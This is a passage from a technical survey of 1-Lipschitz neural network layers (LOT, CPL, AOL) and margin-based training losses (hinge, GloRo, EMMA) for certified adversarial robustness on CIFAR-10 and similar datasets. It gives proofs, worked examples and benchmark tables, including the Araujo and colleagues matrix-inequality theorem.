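Multiplying out gives QᵀQ = (θᵀθ)^(−1/2)(θᵀθ)(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) = I. The formula sets every singular value of θ to 1 and leaves the singular directions unchanged. Björck iteration converges to the same matrix. BCOP applies that iteration to the pieces of a kernel, whereas LOT orthogonalises the whole convolution, one frequency at a time. If θ is already orthogonal, the formula returns it unchanged, so, unlike the Cayley transform, it can produce any orthogonal matrix. It fails only if a singular value of θ is exactly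 zero. Computing the inverse square roots takes on the order of n²c³ operations, as does computing the Cayley inverses. BRO, a later layer, also works frequency by frequency but uses a different formula.

The LOT experiments used the Householder activation and a loss term that rewards larger certificates, so the results do not come from the layer alone. On CIFAR-10, CRA at 36/255 was 63.1% with 10 layers, 64.3% with 20, 64.4% with 30 and 63.5% with 40. The networks still trained at 40 layers, but adding layers beyond 20 brought almost no benefit.

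### Convex potential layers

Meunier and colleagues (2022) treated layers as steps along a continuous motion and, according to Araujo and colleagues, showed that the Cayley and SOC layers correspond to two ways of approximating the same kind of motion. Suppose a point x moves with velocity Ax, where A is skew-symmetric. Its squared length changes at the rate 2xᵀAx, which is zero, so its length stays constant. After one unit of time it reaches exp(A)x, the output of SOC. If we instead take a single step, with the velocity computed at the average of the start and end points, x is multiplied by the Cayley transform of −A/2.

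For the convex potential layer (CPL), they chose a motion that runs downhill on a convex function f, with velocity −∇f(x). For two points x and y moving in this way, half the squared distance between them changes at the rate

−(∇f(x) − ∇f(y))ᵀ(x − y).

This is never positive, because the gradient of a convex function never decreases along a line, so the points never move farther apart. If f is a sum of convex functions of wᵢᵀx + bᵢ, each with the slope-restricted activation σ as its derivative, then the gradient of f is Wσ(Wᵀx + b), where the wᵢ are the columns of W.

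A network takes one finite step of size h along this motion, and too long a step can overshoot and push the points apart. The quadratic constraint from LipSDP gives the limit. Let d be the difference between two inputs and s the resulting change in the activations' outputs. The inputs to the activations change by Wᵀd, and slope restriction implies that sᵀWᵀd ≥ ‖s‖². Hence

‖d − hWs‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖₂²)‖s‖².

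The step is therefore safe if h is at most 2/‖W‖₂². CPL uses the largest safe value:

x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖₂²) · Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and ReLU, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1. Half the step size would give x − ReLU(x), whose gradient is zero for positive x. With more inputs and a single column w, the layer reflects every point on one side of a plane across it, as the Householder activation does. But when W has several columns, they all share one step size. If two columns are perpendicular and the second is half as long as the first, the layer's slope along the second is only 1/2 wherever that column's ReLU is active.

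CPL therefore does not preserve every gradient, but as a residual layer it always passes on a copy of its input. Li and colleagues had removed residual connections from their networks because they knew no natural way to combine them with exact gradient preservation. CPL also needs no matrix inverse or series, only the norm of W. A certificate requires an accurate value for this norm, because an underestimate makes the step too long.

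### Almost-orthogonal layers

The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert (2022) computes WDx + b, where D is a diagonal matrix that divides column i of W by √rᵢ. Here rᵢ = Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ|, and G = WᵀW, so Gᵢⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j. This rescaling doesn't require the spectral norm.

To see that the result is 1-Lipschitz, write y = Dx, so that xᵢ² = rᵢyᵢ². Then

‖Wy‖² = Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|(yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ² = ‖x‖².

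The inequality holds because yᵢyⱼ is never larger in size than the average of yᵢ² and yⱼ².

If the columns are perpendicular, rᵢ is the squared length of column i, and the rescaled columns are exactly orthonormal. For example, AOL turns diag(2, 0.5) into the identity, while spectral normalisation turns it into diag(1, 0.25). Columns that aren't perpendicular have larger sums rᵢ, so AOL shrinks them further. Training can avoid this extra shrinkage by making the columns more nearly perpendicular, and Prach and Lampert found that the trained layers were almost orthogonal.

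For a convolution, AOL combines the kernel with its own transpose and sums the absolute values of the result over channels and positions. This gives one scaling factor per input channel, and the calculation doesn't depend on image size. The layer then applies the rescaled kernel as an ordinary convolution. In 2023, Araujo and colleagues derived both AOL and CPL from a single matrix inequality.

### Results on CIFAR-10

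The table shows results for the six layers as first proposed. The figures for Cayley, SOC, CPL and AOL come from a comparison by Araujo and colleagues. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Layer and network | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | Parameters | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP Large | 72.2% | 58.3% | — | — | 2.5 million | — |
| Cayley Large | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% | 21 million | 30 s |
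| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% | 27 million | 52 s |
| LOT, 20 layers | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% | — | — |
| CPL XL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | 236 million | 163 s |
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 136 million | 64 s |

CRA at 36/255 rose by about 6 points from BCOP to CPL XL, but CPL XL has almost a hundred times as many parameters, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the layer from that of network size. Researchers only later compared the layers under equal budgets.

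The training times in the table may explain why the networks could grow. CPL XL needed about 0.7 seconds per epoch for every million parameters and AOL Large about 0.5, compared with 1.4 for Cayley Large and 1.9 for SOC. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to computation, but CPL and AOL, whose layers are not exactly orthogonal, were clearly faster to train at large sizes.

AOL Large has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but its CRA is the highest by more than 12 points at ε = 108/255 and is 23.7% at ε = 1. Prach and Lampert trained it with a loss designed to raise CRA at large radii, so the layer is not the only reason for these results.

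## 2021–2022: training losses that enlarge the certified radius

AOL Large's high CRA came partly from its training loss. Making every layer 1-Lipschitz sets only the constant L in the certified radius m/(√2·L), so training still has to produce large margins m.

Ordinary cross-entropy favours larger margins. With two classes, an image whose true class leads by m has a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)). An unconstrained network can bring this loss close to zero by enlarging its weights until all its margins are large, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. Between m = 0 and m = 0.6, a range that covers the three usual test radii, the slope of the loss only falls in magnitude from 0.50 to 0.35. Widening a margin that is already sufficient therefore reduces the loss almost as much as widening one that is too small.

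### The hinge loss, the offset and the temperature

The hinge loss counts only the missing part of the margin:

max(0, √2·L·ε − m).

An image with zero hinge loss has a certified radius of at least ε, and widening its margin further brings no reward.

A smoother alternative changes the scores before computing cross-entropy. It subtracts an offset u from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting loss by t. For two classes, this gives

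t · log(1 + e^((u − m)/t)).

Brau and colleagues give √2·L·ε as a typical offset. With that offset and t = 1, the formula is the loss from Lipschitz-margin training, because lowering the true class's score has the same effect as raising all the others. Prach and Lampert added the temperature.

To compare the losses, suppose a 1-Lipschitz network can end training in one of two states. In state A, two images both have a margin of 0.25. In state B, one has a margin of 0.05 and the other 0.55. A radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, so the network certifies both images in state A but only one in state B. The table gives the total loss over the two images.

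| Loss | State A | State B | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1.152 | 1.124 | B |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 1 | 1.337 | 1.304 | B |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.152 | A |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.150 | A |

Ordinary cross-entropy is lower for state B because its average margin is higher. Adding the offset alone does not change this, since the loss curve is still nearly straight at these small margins. A low temperature t makes the curve bend sharply around the required margin. The loss becomes the hinge loss as t approaches 0 and approaches a straight line as t grows, so at high temperatures training maximises the average margin.

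Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature raises CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy more. This fits the results of AOL Large.

### GloRo and the "not certified" class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built the certificate into the classifier's output in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Their GloRo Nets have one extra class, ⊥, which means "not certified".

Let j be the class with the highest ordinary score. For every other class i, let K_ij be an upper bound on how fast the difference between the scores of j and i can change. The score of the extra class is

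f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of { f_i(x) + ε·K_ij }.

The score f_⊥ is the highest that any rival could reach relative to class j if the input moved by ε. If f_j is larger than f_⊥, class j leads every rival i by more than ε·K_ij. A perturbation of length ε can reduce that lead by at most ε·K_ij, so the prediction cannot change. If f_⊥ is at least as large as f_j, some rival i is within ε·K_ij of class j, and the certified radius (f_j − f_i)/K_ij is at most ε. The prediction may still be robust, but the bound does not prove it.

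In the earlier example with scores of 2.1 and 0.9 and L = 1, we can use K_ij = √2. The extra class then scores 0.9 + 0.60 = 1.50 for ε = 108/255, which is below the top score of 2.1, and 2.31 for ε = 1, which is above it.

If the network uses ε/2 in this formula, no two inputs within ε of each other can receive different labels other than ⊥, because their certified balls would overlap. Leino and colleagues call this property global robustness. It requires the network to output ⊥ in a band between the classes.

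Training needs no special loss, because ⊥ is a class that is never correct. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including ⊥, penalises an image unless its true class scores higher than its rivals and ⊥. Training can lower f_⊥ by widening margins or by reducing the network's Lipschitz bound. Leino and colleagues got better results with a two-part loss modelled on TRADES, a method of adversarial training. The first part is cross-entropy on the ordinary scores, and the second penalises the difference between the class probabilities with and without ⊥. The weight on the second part sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

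GloRo bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the spectral norms of its layers, rather than forcing each layer to be 1-Lipschitz. It estimates these norms by power iteration during training, then runs the iteration to convergence once training ends. The certificates depend on this convergence. Researchers later found faults in GloRo's published code.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255. BCP combines a global Lipschitz bound with ranges for individual neurons, and KW trains against a bound from convex optimisation. The certification time is for the whole test set.

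| Method | Clean accuracy | CRA | Total training time | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 1.5 hours | 0.4 s |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 2.6 hours | 5.8 s |
| KW | 60.1% | 50.9% | 8.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| Randomised smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2% | — | 10.2 hours |

KW ran on a different graphics card, so its times are only roughly comparable. Randomised smoothing had the highest CRA, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

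Araujo and colleagues later wrote that the global bounds in GloRo and Lipschitz-margin training were loose. Leino and colleagues' measurements suggest that training makes the bounds much tighter. On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network's upper bound was 15.8, and a search found slopes of up to 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times the true value. Around a typical test image, the steepest slope they found was 3.7, so a bound that applied only near each image could certify radii up to about four times as large.

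### Training with local Lipschitz bounds

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, used such bounds during training. Hein and Andriushchenko had computed local guarantees for networks with one hidden layer, but the new method works for deeper networks. For each image, it takes four steps:

1. Calculate the range of values that each neuron's input can take when the image moves by at most ε.
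2. Find the neurons whose output stays constant over that range, such as ReLUs whose input stays negative.
3. Delete the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to those neurons.
4. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

Deleting a row or column never increases a matrix's spectral norm, so the resulting Lipschitz bound is never larger than the product of the full matrices' spectral norms. Huang and colleagues capped each ReLU at a learned maximum to make more outputs constant. They also added a loss term that pushes neurons' inputs into the ranges where the capped ReLU is constant.

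One of their examples has two layers with weights diag(3, 2, 1), each followed by a ReLU capped at 1, and an output layer with weights (1, 1, 1). The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. Within ε = 0.1 of the input (1, −1, 0), the first neuron in each layer stays at its cap and the second stays at 0. Only the third can vary, and its weights are all 1, so the local bound is 1.

Most of the benefit came from training with the local bound. Applying it to a network already trained with BCP raised CRA on CIFAR-10 from 51.3% to 51.8%, while training with it gave 54.3%. With a clipped version of MaxMin instead of ReLU, the method reached 60.7%, compared with 58.4% for GloRo and 59.2% for the Cayley layer. GloRo with ReLU reached 49.3% on the same architecture, so changing the activation raised CRA more than switching from a global to a local bound.

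The drawback is that every image has its own matrices and needs its own power iteration in each layer. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, power iteration took 137 rounds on average. Huang and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping images that the global bound already certified (51.0%) and images that the network misclassified under attack (35.2%). Computing local bounds for the remaining 13.8% raised CRA by 3.3 points.

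Power iteration also caused trouble during training. With two rounds from a random start, clean accuracy was 76.7% but CRA was 0.5%, because so few rounds gave inaccurate norms and training had fitted the network to them. Two rounds from each image's saved vector gave 54.3% CRA, but required storing vectors for every training image and layer. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, considered local bounds too demanding in time and memory for ImageNet-sized images.

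### Whether a global constraint limits accuracy

Huang and colleagues argued that training under a loose global bound restricts a network too much and lowers its clean accuracy. But a global limit on the true Lipschitz constant does not restrict the predictions, because rescaling a classifier's outputs can meet any limit without changing which class scores highest.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argued that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can draw any decision boundary, and that the loss sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. For two classes, the first claim can be shown by scoring each point by its distance to the chosen boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving a distance d on the same side changes the score by at most d. The straight line between two points on opposite sides crosses the boundary, so their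 distances to it, which add up to the difference in their scores, total at most the distance between them. The score is therefore 1-Lipschitz.

A small example illustrates the second claim. Three training points lie on a line at −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The middle point is in the positive class and the outer two are in the negative class. One 1-Lipschitz function gives them scores of −0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, so it classifies all three correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.05. Another gives them scores of −1, −0.9 and −1, so it misclassifies the middle point but certifies the outer two at radius 1.

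Either function can have the lower hinge loss, depending on the margin, which is the minimum score required on the correct side. With a margin of 0.05, the first function has a total loss of 0 and the second 0.95. With a margin of 1, the totals are 2.85 and 1.9, so the second function has the lower loss. The constraint is the same in both cases.

Leino and colleagues proved a related result for finite training sets. If one classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify the training points at radius ε, then some other classifier can certify the same points, with the same labels, using only its global constant. Their proof uses the signed distance to the boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Points that the original classifier certifies with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, so each lies more than ε from the new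 boundary.

The theorem shows that a global bound can certify a whole training set, but it does not guarantee accuracy on new images. A nearest-neighbour classifier memorises its training labels, even if they are random. Leino and colleagues warn that training may not find a function with such a bound, and that a computed bound may be too loose to certify it. Their CIFAR-10 network was about three times steeper at its steepest known point than around a typical image, whereas the constructed function is equally steep everywhere.

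Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a classifier could be both correct and robust on every image in many standard datasets. The distances between classes therefore do not explain why CRA on CIFAR-10 was still around 60% in 2021. The shortfall must come from generalisation, training, network size or a loose bound, and the theorem does not distinguish between these causes.

### EMMA and logit annealing

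In GloRo's loss, the score of ⊥ depends on a single rival class for each image. Hu and colleagues found that with many classes, the closest rival often changes during training. In the first 100 epochs, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for about 10% in CIFAR-10. Increasing the margin over one rival can shrink the margin over another, so one epoch may undo the progress of the last.

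Their replacement, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), acts on all the rivals at once. For true class y and rival i, the current certified radius is κ_i = (f_y − f_i)/K_yi. EMMA sets ε_i to κ_i, clipped to the range [0, ε]. It then raises each rival's score by ε_i·K_yi and computes cross-entropy.

Suppose the true class scores 1.0 and ε·K_yi is 0.2 for every rival. EMMA treats three rivals differently:

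- A rival at 1.1 is ahead of the true class, so its score does not change. Training first has to correct the prediction.
- A rival at 0.9 is behind, but by less than 0.2. EMMA raises it to 1.0, level with the true class.
- A rival at 0.2 is far enough behind. EMMA raises it by the full 0.2, to 0.4.

The program treats ε_i as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, the middle rival's raised score would equal f_y, and the rival's original score would drop out of the loss.

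Lipschitz-margin training also raises every rival logit, but always by the full amount. Hu and colleagues tested a version of EMMA with this fixed increase. This version constrained the network more strongly, so they had to weaken the data augmentation or lower the training radius to avoid underfitting. The gap between clean accuracy and CRA then widened, and overall performance was worse.

They compared EMMA with GloRo's two-part loss on a plain convolutional network and on LiResNet, their residual architecture, all at ε = 36/255.

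| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, GloRo loss | Clean accuracy, EMMA | CRA, GloRo loss | CRA, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100, LiResNet | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, convolutional | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
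| Tiny-ImageNet, LiResNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Another table in the paper gives 30.3% for the last figure. EMMA raised CRA in every comparison, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. The gains were larger on the datasets with more classes, but clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, so EMMA partly traded accuracy for robustness there. Changing the architecture mattered more, since LiResNet beat the convolutional network by about 7 points of CRA on CIFAR-10 with either loss.

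The training radius also affects this trade-off. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues raised it from a tenth of the test radius to twice the test radius during the first half of training, then kept it there. An image that is only just certified at the larger radius has margin to spare at the test radius.

Cross-entropy keeps rewarding wider margins even on images whose margin is already larger than necessary, as in state B of the first example. Lai and colleagues introduced the logit annealing loss with their BRO layer in 2025 to address this. Brau and colleagues explain that the loss weakens the reward once the margin is well above the target, so that training can use the network's limited capacity on the other images.

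## 2023: one matrix inequality behind the layers

A margin loss gives certificates only if we know the network's Lipschitz constant, and by 2022 researchers had several seemingly unrelated layers that fixed it at 1. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its norm, AOL rescales each column separately, and CPL takes a step down a convex function. In 2023, Araujo and colleagues showed that all of these, and orthogonal layers too, follow from one condition on the weight matrix W:

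WᵀW ⪯ T, where T is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal.

The ith diagonal entry of WᵀW is the squared length of column i of W, and Tᵢᵢ must be at least as large. Every diagonal entry of T is therefore positive, so T has an inverse and a square root.

For any W and T that satisfy the condition, the theorem gives two 1-Lipschitz layers. One is a plain linear layer:

g(x) = WT^(−1/2)x + b.

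The other is a residual layer, in which σ is a slope-restricted activation such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid:

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

In the plain layer, W maps the input to the output, and T has one entry for each input number. In the residual layer, Wᵀ maps the input to a set of hidden units and W maps their outputs back, so T has one entry for each hidden unit.

### The plain layer

If two inputs differ by d, the outputs of the plain layer differ by WT^(−1/2)d. Applying the condition to the vector T^(−1/2)d gives

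‖WT^(−1/2)d‖² = dᵀT^(−1/2)WᵀWT^(−1/2)d ≤ dᵀT^(−1/2)TT^(−1/2)d = ‖d‖².

Conversely, if the layer is 1-Lipschitz, the inequality holds for every d, so WᵀW ⪯ T. For a plain layer with positive T, the condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for the layer to be 1-Lipschitz.

### The residual layer

Araujo and colleagues proved the residual case with the quadratic constraint from LipSDP, the semidefinite method for bounding whole networks. The proof has five steps:

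1. Take two inputs that differ by d. The inputs to the activations then differ by a = Wᵀd. Let s be the difference between the activations' outputs, so that the layer's outputs differ by d − 2WT⁻¹s.
2. Expand the squared length of that difference: ‖d − 2WT⁻¹s‖² = ‖d‖² − 4sᵀT⁻¹a + 4sᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹s.
3. Apply WᵀW ⪯ T to the vector T⁻¹s. The last term is at most 4sᵀT⁻¹s.
4. The squared length is therefore at most ‖d‖² − 4sᵀT⁻¹(a − s).
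5. Slope restriction means that sᵢ(aᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0 for every unit i. Dividing each of these inequalities by Tᵢᵢ and adding them up gives sᵀT⁻¹(a − s) ≥ 0. The squared length is therefore at most ‖d‖².

The Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's slopes, gives a more intuitive proof. Wherever it exists, it is

J = I − 2WT⁻¹DWᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the activations, all between 0 and 1. Write V = WT^(−1/2), the scaled weight matrix of the plain layer, which has norm at most 1. Diagonal matrices commute, so WT⁻¹DWᵀ = VDVᵀ. This matrix is symmetric, and 0 ⪯ VDVᵀ ⪯ VVᵀ ⪯ I, so its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of J = I − 2VDVᵀ therefore lie between −1 and 1. Since J is symmetric, its norm is the largest size of any eigenvalue, which is at most 1. A ReLU layer has no Jacobian at its kinks, but the layer is continuous and the kinks have zero volume,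 so the bound extends to every pair of inputs.

This proof also explains the factor of 2. An eigenvalue of 1 in VDVᵀ becomes −1 in J, so J reflects changes along that eigenvector. A larger factor could make the eigenvalue in J less than −1, and the layer would then stretch some distances. With a factor of 1, the eigenvalues of J would lie between 0 and 1, so the layer could shrink changes but not reflect them.

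If some input activates every ReLU, then D = I there and J = I − 2VVᵀ. Its norm is at most 1 only if ‖V‖₂ ≤ 1, which is equivalent to WᵀW ⪯ T. The condition is therefore also necessary for such a layer to be 1-Lipschitz.

### Which T gives which layer

Araujo and colleagues recovered the earlier layers by choosing T in different ways. Each choice gives both a linear layer and a residual layer, and two of the residual layers were new.

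| Choice of T | Why WᵀW ⪯ T | Plain layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖₂²·I | W stretches no vector by more than ‖W‖₂ | Spectral normalisation | CPL |
| I | The layer is built so that WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layers | x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b), new |
| Row sums of the absolute values in WᵀW | T − WᵀW is diagonally dominant | AOL | The general formula with AOL's T, new |

The reason in the last row relies on diagonal dominance. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if the absolute value of each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, every eigenvalue differs from some diagonal entry by at most that entry's row sum. A diagonally dominant matrix with nonnegative diagonal entries therefore has no negative eigenvalues.

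For AOL, diagonal entry i of T − WᵀW is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW minus (WᵀW)ᵢᵢ, which equals the sum of the other absolute values in that row. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, had proved the same inequality without Gershgorin's theorem.

If a column of W is zero, AOL's T has a zero on its diagonal, so it has no inverse. Araujo and colleagues therefore gave a version of the theorem that replaces T⁻¹ with a diagonal matrix Γ satisfying ΓWᵀWΓ ⪯ Γ. Γ may have zeros on its diagonal, so the program can switch off the unit corresponding to the zero column.

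When σ is ReLU, the new residual layer paired with a square orthogonal layer preserves gradient norms exactly. Its Jacobian is W(I − 2D)Wᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of 0s and 1s. The diagonal entries of I − 2D are therefore all 1 or −1, which makes the Jacobian orthogonal. In the coordinates z = Wᵀx, the layer either leaves zᵢ unchanged or replaces it with −zᵢ − 2bᵢ. CPL acts this way only if all the singular values of W are equal.

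For ReLU, the choice of T adds almost no new functions. Because positive factors can move through a ReLU, we can rewrite the residual layer as

x − 2V·ReLU(Vᵀx + T^(−1/2)b).

Both layers then depend on W and T only through V, apart from the bias, which training can adjust freely. Spectral normalisation can already produce every V of norm 1, because if W = V, dividing W by its norm changes nothing. So whenever AOL's scaled matrix has norm 1, spectral normalisation can produce the same plain layer, and CPL can produce the same residual layer. Any advantage of AOL at equal size must come from how training reaches a good V, or from faster computation.

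### A two-by-two example

Let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then WᵀW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) and eigenvalues 2.618 and 0.382. The spectral choice is T = 2.618·I. The AOL choice is T = diag(2, 3), whose diagonal entries are the row sums 1 + 1 and 1 + 2.

For AOL, T − WᵀW has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so vᵀ(T − WᵀW)v = (v₁ − v₂)² for any vector v, which is never negative. For the spectral choice, the difference has the rows (1.618, −1) and (−1, 0.618), with eigenvalues 0 and 2.236. Both choices satisfy the inequality, and neither T lies below the other.

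The weight matrices of the two plain layers are:

- Spectral normalisation: rows (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 0.618), with singular values 1 and 0.382.
- AOL: rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577), with singular values 1 and 0.408.

AOL is slightly closer to orthogonal. For the residual layers, take ReLU and b = 0, and write p = ReLU(x₁) and q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The outputs are:

- CPL: (x₁ − 0.764(p + q), x₂ − 0.764q).
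- The residual layer with AOL's T: (x₁ − p − 0.667q, x₂ − 0.667q).

The table gives the eigenvalues of their Jacobians. An eigenvalue of 1 or −1 preserves the length of the gradient's component along its eigenvector, and an eigenvalue of 0 removes that component.

| Active ReLUs | CPL | Residual layer with AOL's T |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Only the one for x₁ | 1 and 0.236 | 1 and 0 |
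| Only the one for x₁ + x₂ | 1 and −0.528 | 1 and −0.333 |
| Both | −1 and 0.708 | −1 and 0.667 |

Although AOL gives the better plain layer, CPL preserves at least as much of the gradient in every row of this table. The eigenvalues of J are 1 − 2μ, where μ is an eigenvalue of VDVᵀ. They are furthest from zero when μ is near 0 or 1, and are zero at μ = 1/2, the value that AOL's T gives the unit for x₁. A scaling that brings V closer to orthogonal can therefore make the residual layer worse at passing gradients. A very large T preserves gradients almost perfectly, but only because it makes the layer almost the identity.

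The same W shows why T must be diagonal in the residual layer. T = WᵀW satisfies the inequality with equality but isn't diagonal. The proof for the plain layer still works, and the result, W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), is the formula behind LOT. But the residual formula is no longer 1-Lipschitz. Without a bias, it sends (1, −3) to (−1, −1) and (2, −3) to (−2, 1), so two points at distance 1 end up about 2.24 apart. Step 5 of the proof fails because it weights each unit separately and cannot mix units. The same mistake had invalidated LipSDP-Network.

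### Why AOL's scaling is the best of its kind

Araujo and colleagues offered an explanation for AOL's almost orthogonal weights, based on the distance between VᵀV and I, which is zero exactly when the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1. They measured this distance with the Frobenius norm of I − VᵀV, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and with the trace of I − VᵀV, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is at least as large as the Frobenius norm because WᵀW ⪯ T ensures that I − VᵀV has no negative eigenvalues.

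Their theorem compares all the diagonal matrices T for which T − WᵀW is diagonally dominant with a nonnegative diagonal. Among these, AOL's T minimises both measures. For the trace, the proof is short. Write G = WᵀW, so that the trace is

Σᵢ (1 − Gᵢᵢ/Tᵢᵢ).

Each term decreases as Tᵢᵢ decreases. Diagonal dominance requires Tᵢᵢ to be at least the sum of the absolute values in row i of G, and AOL sets Tᵢᵢ equal to that sum.

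The published proof for the Frobenius norm wrongly claims that no entry of I − VᵀV shrinks in absolute value when T grows. The off-diagonal entries, −Gᵢⱼ/√(TᵢᵢTⱼⱼ), do. The theorem is still true. Let pᵢ = 1/Tᵢᵢ, so that T⁻¹ is the diagonal matrix of the pᵢ. The derivative of the squared Frobenius norm with respect to pᵢ is twice the i-th diagonal entry of GT⁻¹G − G. Since WT⁻¹Wᵀ = VVᵀ ⪯ I, multiplying by Wᵀ on the left and W on the right gives GT⁻¹G ⪯ G. The derivative is therefore never positive, so the smallest permitted Tᵢᵢ again minimizes the norm.

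Diagonal dominance is sufficient for WᵀW ⪯ T but not necessary. In the two-by-two example, both measures equal 0.833 for AOL and 0.854 for spectral normalisation. The best diagonal T that satisfies the inequality is about diag(1.707, 3.414), which gives 0.828. The first row of T − WᵀW is then (0.707, −1), so the matrix is not diagonally dominant, but its smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the inequality still holds.

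The difference can be much larger. Let the six columns of a 3 × 6 matrix W be unit vectors along the lines that join opposite corners of a regular icosahedron. The inner product of any two is 0.447 or −0.447, and WWᵀ = 2I. With T = 2I, the scaled matrix has three perpendicular rows of length 1, the best possible result for a layer with six inputs and three outputs. AOL instead scales by the absolute row sums of WᵀW, which are all 1 + 5 × 0.447 = 3.236, so the three singular values of its scaled matrix are only 0.786. AOL does worse here because it takes absolute values, which ignore that the positive and negative inner products largely cancel.

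The theorem describes the best T for a fixed W but doesn't show that training moves W towards an orthogonal matrix. The pressure towards orthogonality still comes from the extra shrinkage that AOL applies to columns that aren't perpendicular. In the icosahedron example, training could reduce AOL's disadvantage by changing W.

Araujo and colleagues also considered minimising the same distances over every T that satisfies WᵀW ⪯ T. A solver can handle this convex problem for small matrices, but solving it while training a large network is impractical. Training needs a formula for T that is quick to evaluate at every update. In his 2023 lecture notes, Hu, who co-authored the theorem, still called the best choice of T an open question.

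### The view from control theory

In control theory, a Lur'e system is a linear system connected in a loop with a fixed nonlinear component. Araujo and colleagues wrote the residual layer in this form, with x′ as its output:

x′ = x − 2WT⁻¹w, v = Wᵀx + b, w = σ(v).

Each layer corresponds to one step of time. The theorem shows that as two inputs pass through the network, the distance between them never grows. Control engineers call a quantity used this way a Lyapunov function. Every layer here uses the same one, the squared Euclidean distance, so we can chain layers with different weights in any order.

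A control engineer usually starts with a given system and searches numerically for multipliers that prove it stable. Araujo and colleagues instead chose the system so that a formula supplies the multipliers. Hu shows why this works by starting from the condition for a general layer Ax + Bσ(Cx + b), a matrix inequality with four blocks in which A, B, C and the multipliers are all entangled. Substituting the residual layer and the multiplier 2T⁻¹ makes three of the blocks zero. The remaining one gives

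4T⁻¹(WᵀW − T)T⁻¹ ⪯ 0,

which is the condition WᵀW ⪯ T. The off-diagonal blocks cancel because the layer uses the same W on the way in and on the way out. For an arbitrary correction F, by contrast, Murari and colleagues note that it is hard to improve on the bound 1 + Lip(F) for the layer x + F(x).

The residual half of the theorem also follows from an earlier result. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CPL, proved that a gradient descent step on a convex function is 1-Lipschitz if the step size is at most 2/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the function's gradient. CPL gives every hidden unit the same weight in that function. If unit i instead has weight 1/Tᵢᵢ, the gradient is WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b). The condition WᵀW ⪯ T ensures that this gradient's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so a step of size 2 is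 1-Lipschitz. Each hidden unit therefore has its own step size, 2/Tᵢᵢ, instead of the single one CPL uses.

### More than one layer

The condition bounds each layer separately, so, unlike LipSDP, it never lets one layer stretch distances and another make up for it.

The true Lipschitz constant of such a network can also be far below 1 because, as Prach and Lampert note, the layers' directions of greatest stretch rarely line up. Ten copies of the spectral layer from the two-by-two example, applied in sequence without biases or activations, have a true constant of 0.08. Ten copies of the AOL layer have 0.12. A certificate that assumes L = 1 would then understate the safe radius by a factor of about 12 for the spectral layers and about 8 for the AOL layers.

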